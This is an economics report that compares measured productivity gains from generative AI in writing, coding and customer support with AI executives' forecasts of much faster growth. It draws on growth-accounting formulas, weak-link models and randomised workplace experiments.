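# AI productivity gains in routine content and code work, compared with the claims of an intelligence revolution

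## The promises and how to test them

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code from a written request. It came into everyday use after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. People quickly began using it for small jobs such as product descriptions, routine articles, stock images, simple scripts and standard web pages. These jobs, which can fairly be called low-end content and code work, are short, self-contained and easy to check.

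The heads of the companies that build such systems expect far more from them. They describe a change in output and work as large as the industrial revolution or larger, and faster, which this report calls an intelligence revolution. OpenAI calls the period the Intelligence Age, as in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The gains that researchers have measured in small writing and coding jobs may be the start of that revolution, or they may be little more than a good improvement in office tools. To tell which, we need to know what the forecasters promised and by what date.

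### Tools, jobs and growth

Most of the widely quoted forecasts come from three chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their claims cover what the tools will do, what will happen to jobs, and how fast the economy will grow. These changes would play out over different periods, but public argument tends to mix them up. For example, people cite a good coding tool as evidence for the growth forecasts, or a flat unemployment rate as evidence that the tools do not work.

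Amodei made the most easily checked promise about AI tools on March 10, 2025. He expected AI to write 90 percent of code within three to six months and thought it might write essentially all of it within twelve (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Both deadlines have passed, the later one in March 2026. He did not say whose code he meant. The forecast came roughly true at Anthropic. In January 2026, Axios' column *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put AI's share of the programming on the company's products at 90 percent. But Anthropic sells coding models, and its engineers work alongside the people who build them, so its share is weak evidence of how much code AI writes at a bank.

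The promise also concerned the share of code AI would write, which doesn't measure how much more programmers would produce. AI could write 90 percent of the lines and the productivity gain could still be small if programmers spent the time saved on specifying, reading and repairing code. Amodei partly acknowledged this in the same talk, saying that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure. He expected human productivity to rise as long as such tasks remained, but thought AI would eventually take them over too.

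Other promises about AI tools are less precise. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in January 2025 that his company and its rivals would probably have an AI that could serve as "a sort of mid-level engineer" within the year (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). That year is over, but the claim is hard to test because nobody has defined what a mid-level engineer does. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman predicted agents that do real cognitive work in 2025, probably systems that find novel insights in 2026, and perhaps robots that do tasks in the physical world in 2027. Agents arrived on time, and so did novel insights, at least in mathematics, where Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems.

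The best-known promise about jobs is a warning from Amodei, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period runs from May 2026 to May 2030, and nothing of that size has happened so far. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found that workers in jobs with many tasks that Claude automates had fared no worse on unemployment than others, but he noted weaker hiring of young people in the most exposed roles, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why*.

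Amodei has also changed the wording of his warning. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he first restated it as jobs that AI could "displace" and then as jobs "disrupted", and agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs at the time. In May 2026 he turned to the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. On this view, if AI does 90% of a job, people spend all day on the other 10% and get about ten times as much done. He added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could bring "weird behaviors" and a big disruption, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. A month later he called lasting job loss a possible "intrinsic property of the technology". A job that changes beyond recognition is disrupted, but the unemployment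 rate may stay the same, so the verdict in 2030 will depend a good deal on whether readers judge him on "displace" or "disrupted".

Promises about growth are the largest and the hardest to put a date on. Hassabis said in a 2025 interview that the change would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster" (summarised in Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*). He repeated the comparison in June 2026 at an event held by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). He ties the change to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years and expected its effects to unfold over a decade instead of a century. He has not said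 what quantity would be ten times bigger.

Amodei has at least given growth rates. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each able to work alone for days or weeks, at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought this could exist as early as 2026, and his forecasts cover the five to ten years after it does. He described growth of 20% a year in the developing world as a "dream scenario" that would not happen by default. In January 2026 he cited the same essay for a broader claim, sustained growth of 10–20% a year in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces), without mentioning poor countries. *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024) said superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, might be "a few thousand days" away,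 which points to the early 2030s.

None of these growth promises has reached its deadline, so national statistics for 2026 cannot refute them and can at most show whether the promised growth has begun. Each deadline is counted from the arrival of some very powerful AI. There is no agreed test for that arrival, so a disappointing decade can always count as a late start. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, plus or minus a year or two. That margin is reasonable for a forecast about 2035, but it makes a forecast of three to six months meaningless.

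Banks and consultancies made much smaller claims. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise the world's annual output by 7% over about ten years, and McKinsey put the value of 63 business uses at $2.6–4.4 trillion a year. An economy that grows 2% a year, a usual pace for a rich country, is 1.22 times its starting size after ten years. Goldman's extra 7% would make it about 1.30 times, while growth of 10% a year would make it 2.6 times. The Goldman forecast could therefore come true in full and still fall well short of an intelligence revolution.

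### The sceptics

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, put the likely gain lower still, at about 0.5% in productivity over a decade. "I don't think we should belittle 0.5% in 10 years", he said, but he called it "disappointing relative to the promises" of the industry and of technology journalists. *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026) also quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who finds AI "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Slok was adapting the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were everywhere but in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth did pick up between 1995 and 2005, so gains from AI could also appear later.

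In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that AI's effects will arrive slowly. A new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and firms and institutions have to reorganise around it. They expect that last step to take decades however quickly the models improve. They do not think AI is weak or that its effects will be small, and they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

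Amodei accepts some of this. His 2024 essay listed limits on what intelligence can do, including the fixed speed of experiments, missing data, and laws and habits. His 2026 essay granted that adoption is slow and gave this as the reason his jobs forecast allowed up to five years. But he doesn't think the obstacles will last. He argues that companies find out where a model is weak, collect tasks of that kind and train the next model on them, often within months, and that start-ups will replace old firms that are slow to adopt AI. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long people will keep doing the parts of the work that AI has not yet taken over.

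### What to measure

AI can automate a task or augment the person doing it. Under automation, AI does the task and a person at most checks the result, as when a shop owner asks for two hundred product descriptions, skims them and puts them online. Under augmentation, a person still does the task but gets more done per hour, as when a copywriter has AI suggest ten openings and then writes the piece. Both may save the same amount of time, but they probably affect the copywriter's employment differently.

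A task-level gain is the time saved or the extra output on one defined task. The two measures give different numbers. If a description that took 30 minutes now takes 18, the writer saves 40% of the time and produces 67% more per hour.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. An agency whose staff work 400 hours and produce 400 pages makes one page an hour. If the staff produce 500 pages in the same hours, labour productivity has risen 25%. For a whole economy, statisticians measure output as the total value of goods and services, adjusted for inflation.

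Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the growth in output that neither more labour nor more capital explains:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in hours)

Suppose output grows 5%, hours do not change, and firms have 10% more capital because they bought computers. If capital earns 30% of income, TFP growth is 5 − 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 0 = 2%. Labour productivity grew 5%, but three of those five percentage points came from the added computers. The distinction matters in an investment boom, when heavy spending on data centres can raise output per hour before TFP rises.

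### From a task to an economy

The evidence on AI comes from several stages in a chain. Someone completes a task faster; the task becomes part of a finished product; customers or colleagues use the product; the firm that made it produces more, or produces the same amount in fewer hours; and the gains of many firms add up to a change in the national figures. Pass-through is the share of a gain at one stage that reaches the next.

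An invented example shows how much of a gain on one task can disappear before it reaches the whole economy. Say a firm's help pages take ten hours each, four of them for drafting, and AI halves the drafting time. Output per hour of drafting doubles, but a page still takes eight hours, a saving of 20%. If the help-page team accounts for a tenth of the firm's hours, the firm saves 2%, and if firms like it account for a tenth of all work in the country, the country saves 0.2%. The calculation also assumes that the freed hours go to something equally valuable. If the team uses them to write more pages that nobody reads, neither the firm nor the country gains anything. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that Amodei himself has invoked, applies to the middle steps, where the part that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. Economists call such a part a bottleneck or weak link.

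Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and compared adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them. After firms took up coding agents, which carry out a programming task and return the result, engineers added 30% more lines of code. The change in finished, deployed work was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the estimates rule out a rise above 12%. Colleagues had to review the extra code. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes.

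A small number at the end of the chain does not settle the matter either, because cheaper products can find new buyers, as coal did, and an average taken today misses improvements in next year's models. AI may also speed up AI research, and that possibility is the main reason for the much shorter forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). But a 40% saving on a writing task is no reason to expect a country to become 40% richer, or even 4% richer, until someone has examined the steps in between.

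The early experiments tested chatbots and autocomplete tools, which suggest code as the programmer types, and these were much weaker than the systems of late 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the testing organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that AI research needs, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. METR rates a task by how long it takes a person. In its earlier results, the length of task that the best models can complete doubled every four months, and the update found some abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the evaluations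 that AI designed for them useful. Everyday work inside the AI companies also looks harder than the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 and 41 times too long.

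## What economic theory predicts from cheaper writing and code

Economists have a standard rule for getting from cheaper work of one kind to a gain for the whole economy. The American economist Charles Hulten published it in 1978. Suppose a country spends 5% of its income on some kind of work, and that work becomes 10% cheaper. The country can then buy everything it bought before and have 0.5% of its income left over. For AI, Hulten's theorem takes this form:

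TFP gain ≈ share of GDP that the affected tasks make up × average cost saving on those tasks

The rule can be applied without knowing who uses the cheaper work or what they make with it, because in a competitive economy the price of a task already reflects what it adds to the final product. The rule is exact only for very small changes, but economists also use it as an approximation for larger ones.

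### One formula, two forecasts

Acemoglu, the MIT sceptic, applied the rule to AI in a 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He split each of the rule's two terms in two, which gives four inputs.

He began with the share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI, meaning tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, and took a figure of 19.9% from work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. He then assumed that 23% of those tasks would be worth handing to AI within ten years, because Maja Svanberg and colleagues had found that AI would pay for itself in that share of image-recognition tasks at US firms. That leaves 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6% of GDP.

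For the saving on labour he took 27%, the average from two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer service. But wages make up only part of what a task costs, 53.5% in his figures, and AI doesn't make the office or the equipment cheaper. The saving on the whole cost is therefore 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, about 0.07 percentage points a year. (His better-known figure of about 0.5% comes from the same calculation, with a smaller saving on tasks that are harder for AI to learn.)

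Two French economists, Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put other numbers into the same formula and got ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two calculations side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth doing with AI | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
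| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The top two rows alone account for a factor of about 6.5. The two sides measured exposure differently. Eloundou's team assessed whether AI could cut the time that tasks take, while the 60% comes from Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require. Aghion and Bunel simply assume that this 60% share of tasks is about equal to the share of GDP. This assumption is probably the weakest part of their estimate.

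They have a better case on the second row. Acemoglu gets 23% by holding the cost of AI fixed for a decade, but computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year. If that continues, Svanberg's method gives about 50% after ten years, or about 80% if costs halve every year. For the labour saving, Aghion and Bunel added an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant gained 55.8%. Acemoglu had left it out because the task was too narrow. Both sides also treat a productivity gain as an equal cut in cost, which overstates the saving a little.

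Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 points a year, with every input at its low end, to 1.24, with every input at its high end. Models of how the gains spread between industries give estimates within that range. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth* estimates AI's contribution at 0.25–0.6 points a year, and Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, estimate up to 0.9. Aghion and Bunel get similar figures from history, estimating that an AI wave like Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s would add 1.3 points a year, and one like the American computer boom around 2000 would add 0.8.

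The formula can also give much larger gains if its inputs are larger. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses a similar approach for three scenarios up to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. In the modest scenario, AI affects 20% of tasks, people use it for a fifth of the work on those tasks, and US GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. In the middle scenario, GDP is 8.3% higher. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, takes part in 60% of the work on them and cuts the cost by more than half. GDP is then 32% higher and growing 15% a year.

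### The wage bill for writing and code

The same rule gives a rough figure for the jobs that AI has changed most so far. American employers had 1,687,890 software developers in May 2025, at an average wage of $148,100, according to official figures reproduced in Office Blues' *Software Developers*. Their wages come to about $250 billion a year.

Writers, translators and designers are far fewer. A generous assumption is one million of them at the average US wage, which was $69,770 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). That adds $70 billion and brings the total to $320 billion.

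A 30% saving would come to $96 billion a year. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the experiments and found productivity gains of roughly 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in real workplaces, so 30% across everything these people do is on the high side.

Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the middle scenario above puts the US economy at $36.3 trillion in 2030. Removing AI's 8.3% and five years of ordinary 2% growth leaves about $30 trillion for 2025, so the saving is about 0.3% of GDP. Spread over ten years, that is 0.03 percentage points of growth a year, too little to see in national statistics.

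The result changes only a little with the assumptions. If benefits add 40% to the wage bill, the gain is a little over 0.4%. Many people outside the developer count also write code, so an upper limit is the whole official group of computer and mathematical occupations. Salary by Occupation's *Computer and Mathematical Occupations* puts this group at 5.2 million jobs with an average wage of $116,810 in May 2024. With that group instead of developers, the wage bill is about $680 billion and the gain about 0.7% of GDP, or 0.07 points a year. Even if AI did all of this work for nothing, the rule would give a one-off gain of about 2%. Goldman Sachs's forecast of 7% depends on large savings in many other occupations, and the AI companies' forecasts depend on something outside the formula.

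### What the formula leaves out

Hulten's rule holds the affected tasks' share of GDP constant, but that share may change when a task becomes much cheaper. Further savings matter less if people spend a smaller share of their income on the task, and more if they spend a larger one. For the cost reductions that most forecasters consider, this makes little difference. In the extreme scenario, multiplying the inputs gives a TFP gain of 14.4%, against 13.4% in the full model, according to the MIT Stone Center. The approximation is badly wrong only when a task becomes almost free.

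The formula also covers only cheaper production of things people already buy. If a florist commissions a small program that would have been too expensive before, the old wage bill doesn't include it, and the calculation misses most of its value.

The most serious omission is AI's effect on research. An ordinary cost saving raises the level of output once. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the example of the light bulb. Productivity grew faster while people were installing light bulbs, and then the effect faded. They contrast this with the microscope, which helped scientists make further discoveries. If AI is like the microscope, it could raise the growth rate for a long time. Aghion and Bunel left out the effect on research and said their estimate might therefore be a lower bound. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu for dismissing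 this effect in a single sentence, and argues that even a moderate shift towards computer-heavy research could double productivity growth.

### Weak links

The opposing argument is that the simple formula overstates the gains when AI greatly improves one kind of work and leaves the rest unchanged. This argument goes back to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who named his theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If a product needs ten steps and workers get each one right 90% of the time, the product comes out right 35% of the time. Making one step perfect raises that only to 39%.

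Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, applies the idea to computers. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he says we each have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains that this is because people still have to decide which calculation to run, even though computers carry out enormous calculations in an instant.

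How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input replaces another. Above 1, plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, as with butter and margarine. Below 1 it can't, as with cars and drivers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what happens when machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, while everything else stays the same:

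new GDP ÷ old GDP = [1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity σ of 0.5, unlimited free software raises GDP by about 2%, much the same as the upper limit from the wage bill. They also try a third of GDP, a rough figure for all the work that people do at a computer. GDP then rises by a little under 20% with their preferred σ of 0.3, rises by 50% with 0.5, and more than triples with 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists haven't settled. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that published estimates run from below 1 to above 1.

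The same reasoning works inside a single firm, where one stage feeds the next. A programmer writes code, a colleague reviews it, and the company releases it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, give a formula for how much of a gain at one stage reaches the next:

gain at the next stage = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the factor by which output at the earlier stage rises, so A = 2 means twice as much code. θ (theta) is the weight of that output at the next stage, measured as the percentage by which the next stage grows when the earlier one grows by 1%. The weight of the human effort at the next stage, such as reviewing, is 1 − θ. σ is the elasticity of substitution between the code and that effort, and ρ (rho) is σ converted to the form used in the formula. The result is a multiple, so 1.21 means a rise of 21%.

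With σ = 0.25, the value Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated for software work, and θ = 0.5, ρ = −0.75/0.25 = −3. If the amount of code doubles, the gain is [0.5 × 2⁻³ + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3), or about 1.21. The table shows the gains from larger increases, and the gains if code could replace reviewing more easily.

| Rise in code | σ = 0.25 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 4.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
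| Twice as much | 21% | 41% | 46% |
| Ten times as much | 26% | 216% | 333% |
| Unlimited | 26% | no limit | no limit |

The elasticity of substitution hardly matters for a 10% rise, which is why Hulten's rule can ignore it, but it largely determines the gain from a tenfold rise. At σ = 0.25, going from twice as much code to ten times as much adds only about 5 percentage points to the gain, and writing still more code adds almost nothing because reviewers can't read any faster.

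The gain also shrinks at each later stage of production. If two more stages follow with the same θ and σ, unlimited code raises output at the next stage by 26%, at the one after by 10% and at the last by less than 5%. A tool that modestly improves the final stage can therefore raise final output more than one that greatly improves the first.

The limit is much looser for low-end work. A routine product description needs little work between draft and publication, so θ may be close to 0.9. With σ still at 0.25, doubling the number of drafts then produces 68% more finished descriptions, and no number of drafts can raise output by more than about 115%. This fits the pattern of large gains on small, self-contained jobs. But such jobs make up a small share of the economy, and the formula doesn't account for whether there is demand for the extra descriptions.

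Demirer and colleagues also hold human effort at the later stages fixed, as they acknowledge. In practice, a programmer who no longer has to write code can spend that time reviewing it. Suppose writing and reviewing used to take equal time and all the freed hours go into reviewing. The ceiling at σ = 0.25 then rises from 26% to about 150%. Amodei's appeal to the Jevons paradox relies on this kind of shift. His argument holds only to the extent that the people AI frees can do the remaining work and customers want more of the product.

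### The case for acceleration

The formula gives a ceiling because people still do the later stages (reviewing, testing and releasing the code) at their old speed. Demirer and colleagues say that even unlimited automation of one stage gives a limited gain unless AI fully automates the later stages too.

Jones and Tonetti apply this to the whole economy. If people must always do 5% of tasks, such as running a kindergarten class or comforting a confused patient at night, infinite automation of the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6 at σ = 0.3. After that, growth falls back to the slow rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. Aghion, Jones and Jones studied such explosions in earlier work on AI and growth.

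Research makes this possible sooner because better machines produce more output, some of which pays for research, and that research produces still better machines that can take over more tasks, including research tasks. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of this loop with a number, Φ (phi), which is roughly the percentage by which output eventually rises when research spending rises 1%. If Φ is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and growth settles at a steady rate, but if it is above 1, each round adds more and income in their model becomes infinite at a definite date.

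They estimate Φ at 0.95 if machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, and at 2.06 if all machines start improving as fast as computers have. In the first case, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, it exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even in the second case, the explosion takes decades because the last human tasks limit growth until machines can do them.

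These dates are much less certain than the mechanism. Both cases base the speed of automation on the past, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links. The critics have a point, because we can't use a model fitted to tractors, typewriters and office computers to predict how quickly a general-purpose AI will take over the tasks those machines left to people.

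But research has weak links too. Korinek and colleagues find that by 2030 AI's help with research would raise labour productivity by well under 1%, even in their extreme scenario, because experiments still need physical work and new ideas take time to accumulate. They consider this a lower bound because they left out some of the feedback between research and automation. The growth economist Benjamin Jones and his co-authors estimate that research output in computer science and statistics could rise as much as 15-fold if AI did everything that needs no physical activity. For chemistry and biology they estimate a three- or fourfold rise, as EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports. If they are right, any acceleration should show first in software.

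The same article describes recent work by the economist Alex Imas and co-authors, who distinguish two thresholds in AI capability. The first is competence at individual tasks such as writing, coding and mathematics. As AI passes it, wages and prices change gradually and people and machines divide the work differently, but industries keep much the same structure. The second is coordination, the ability of AI agents to organise work among themselves inside a firm. Imas and co-authors argue that crossing a critical level of coordination could abruptly change employment, wages and the dominance of large firms.

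In the weak-link account, human stages such as handing work over, checking it and deciding who does what next limit the gains from faster drafting and coding. If AI takes over these stages together, progress could look slow for years and then speed up sharply, so a small gain today would be poor evidence about the next decade. This argument is still theoretical, and it would be much more useful with a way to measure how close AI is to that point.

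### The quantities to measure

To choose between these forecasts, we need the cost saving, the share of tasks affected and the pass-through. The cost saving is the time and money saved after subtracting the cost of the AI and of checking and correcting its output. Experiments with writers and programmers can measure most of this, though usually for short tasks. The share of tasks should reflect pay and actual use, because AI saves nothing on tasks it could do but isn't used for.

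Pass-through is the hardest of these to observe, because researchers have to follow the same work from the draft or code to something customers use. It also matters most for the claim of an intelligence revolution. If pass-through rises with each new generation of tools, AI is removing the weak links and growth could accelerate. If it stays low while drafting and coding keep getting faster, weak links still limit economic growth, and cheaper writing and code will add only a little to it.

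## Experiments with writers and other text workers

Acemoglu's 27% figure for labour savings is based on two studies, one of professional writing and one of customer support, which used models that are now several generations old. Researchers have since run larger trials, a few of which also checked whether the AI text brought in more clicks or sales.

In most of these studies, researchers randomly choose who may use AI, give everyone the same job and compare the two groups. Keen or skilled workers therefore don't end up mostly in one group, and a difference too large to be luck must come from the AI. The drawback is that the researchers also choose the job, which usually takes less than an hour, comes with clear instructions and pays the same however quickly people finish. Outside the experiment, a client who learns that a press release now takes 17 minutes might pay less for it, order more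 of them or stop hiring a writer.

### Time and quality

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, reports an experiment run in January and February 2023 with 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two writing jobs of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email, and half could use ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) for the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing who had used AI. The group without ChatGPT averaged 27 minutes and scored 3.8 on a seven-point scale. The ChatGPT group took about 40% less time and scored 4.5.

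A third of the people with access to ChatGPT handed in its first answer unchanged. About half edited it, but most of these spent two minutes or less, and people who edited for longer didn't get better grades. The finished texts scored no higher than ChatGPT's raw output, so its use was closer to automation than to augmentation.

The tasks also suited ChatGPT because they needed clear, fairly generic prose and didn't require factual accuracy or knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their jobs, mostly because it lacked that kind of knowledge.

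In a 2023 experiment summarised in Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and co-authors gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks the model could handle, the consultants using it finished 12.2% more work, were 25.1% faster and produced results that graders rated 40% higher. On tasks beyond the model's abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without it, apparently because they trusted confident wrong answers. Newer models can do many things that GPT-4 couldn't, so the 19-point figure is out of date. But people can still rely on a model where it fails, and they may find its errors harder to spot as these become rarer.

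*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) uses data on 5,172 customer-support agents at a Fortune 500 software firm. The agents received an AI assistant at different times, so the study compares those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, because managers might have chosen who got the assistant first, but it covers ordinary work over many months.

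*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that did use random assignment. For four weeks in early 2024, half of 5,940 support agents, all with less than a year in the job, saw suggestions from Alibaba's Qwen models about what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access to the tool cut the time to identify the problem by 7.9%, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. Many agents ignored the suggestions. For those who used them, the savings were 27.6% and 4.1%.

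The gap between those last two figures is a small example of a weak link. Identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes, so even a large saving there could shorten the chat by only about 2%. The rest of the 4.1% came from faster replies later in the conversation. Customers gave slightly better ratings but came back with the same problem within three days as often as before, after 38% of chats.

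### Clicks and sales

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) had advertisements graded and also measured whether people clicked on them, which is what the client wants. In October 2024 they asked 2,234 Americans to make ads for a think tank's annual report and randomly paired each with another person or an AI agent. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, could chat, edit text and generate images. In 40 minutes, people with an AI partner made 50% more ads each than people with a human partner. Other people who rated the ads preferred the text from human-AI teams but the images from human pairs.

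Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the 11,024 ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked on them 7,546 times. The two groups' ads did equally well on clicks, cost per click and the time readers spent on the report. Ads with better text attracted more clicks, but the AI teams' advantage in text raised clicks by only about 1%, too little to show up in the overall comparison.

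Making equally effective ads with less labour is a real saving, provided the client wants that many ads. But the 50% gain overstates how much the AI contributed, because it is measured per person and a human pair's output is divided by two. By the published totals, a pair finished about 7.6 ads, against 5.8 for one person with AI. Everyone had a human or AI partner, so we can't tell how many ads a person would have made alone.

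How people use AI also affects how many clicks their ads get. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Chen and Chan, who had experts and non-experts write ads and then counted clicks on social media. Some participants had a language model draft the ad, and others wrote it themselves and asked the model for feedback. Non-experts who asked for feedback caught up with the experts. Experts who let the model write the draft did worse than experts without AI.

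The largest study of sales comes from one of the world's biggest cross-border shopping platforms. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven randomised experiments from September 2023 to June 2024, with samples of up to 13 million customers. Two of the researchers were consultants to the company at the time and a third worked there. They had detailed sales data for five of the experiments:

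| Use of AI | What the comparison group got | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | An automatic message that no help was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreting search queries | Basic translation of the query | +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | The existing human text, if any | +2.1% |
| Push messages to phones | About 2,000 messages written by staff | +1.6%, could be chance |
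| Titles for Google ads | Titles written by people | −4.5%, could be chance |

The gain was largest where the comparison group got no help at all. Product descriptions are the typical low-end writing job. The platform added the AI text to whatever people had already written, and nearly half of the products had little or no text. The experiment therefore measured what a description is worth to a shop that lacks one, which was about one cent per visitor. Returns of these products also fell by 3.9%, so the descriptions probably didn't mislead buyers.

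Where AI copy competed directly with human copy, the researchers found no clear gain in sales. The push messages came closest to one. The platform generated 2.7 million versions and slightly more people bought something, but only about 40% of the group meant to receive AI messages got them. The AI-written ad titles attracted fewer views and clicks than the human ones, possibly because the company hadn't adapted the model to advertising and the model left out words that shoppers search for.

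These sales gains are much smaller than the 40% time saving in the writing experiment, but a shop could gain 2% in sales and also cut the cost of writing to almost nothing. The benefit to the economy may be smaller than the sales gain, because some of the extra purchases probably replaced purchases from other shops.

Workers can also save time without producing more. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* describes a six-month Microsoft experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies. In the later months, active users of the AI tools spent about two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers found no clear sign that these users spent the saved time on other tasks.

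### What newer models changed

Most of these experiments tested a single model, so they can't show how the gains grow as models improve. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, the economist Ali Merali (2024) assigned each of 300 professional translators one of 13 models or none. With AI, a ten-minute translation took 31% less time, at similar or slightly better quality. Models trained with ten times as much computation cut the time by a further 12.3% and also raised the translations' grades.

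Merali estimates that the customer-support assistant was trained with about a hundredth of the computation used for the largest models in this trial, and the ChatGPT of early 2023 with about a tenth. If support and writing work improved in the same proportion as translation, repeating the two older experiments with the best models of 2024 would raise the gain from 14% to about 25% in customer support and from 40% to about 55% in writing.

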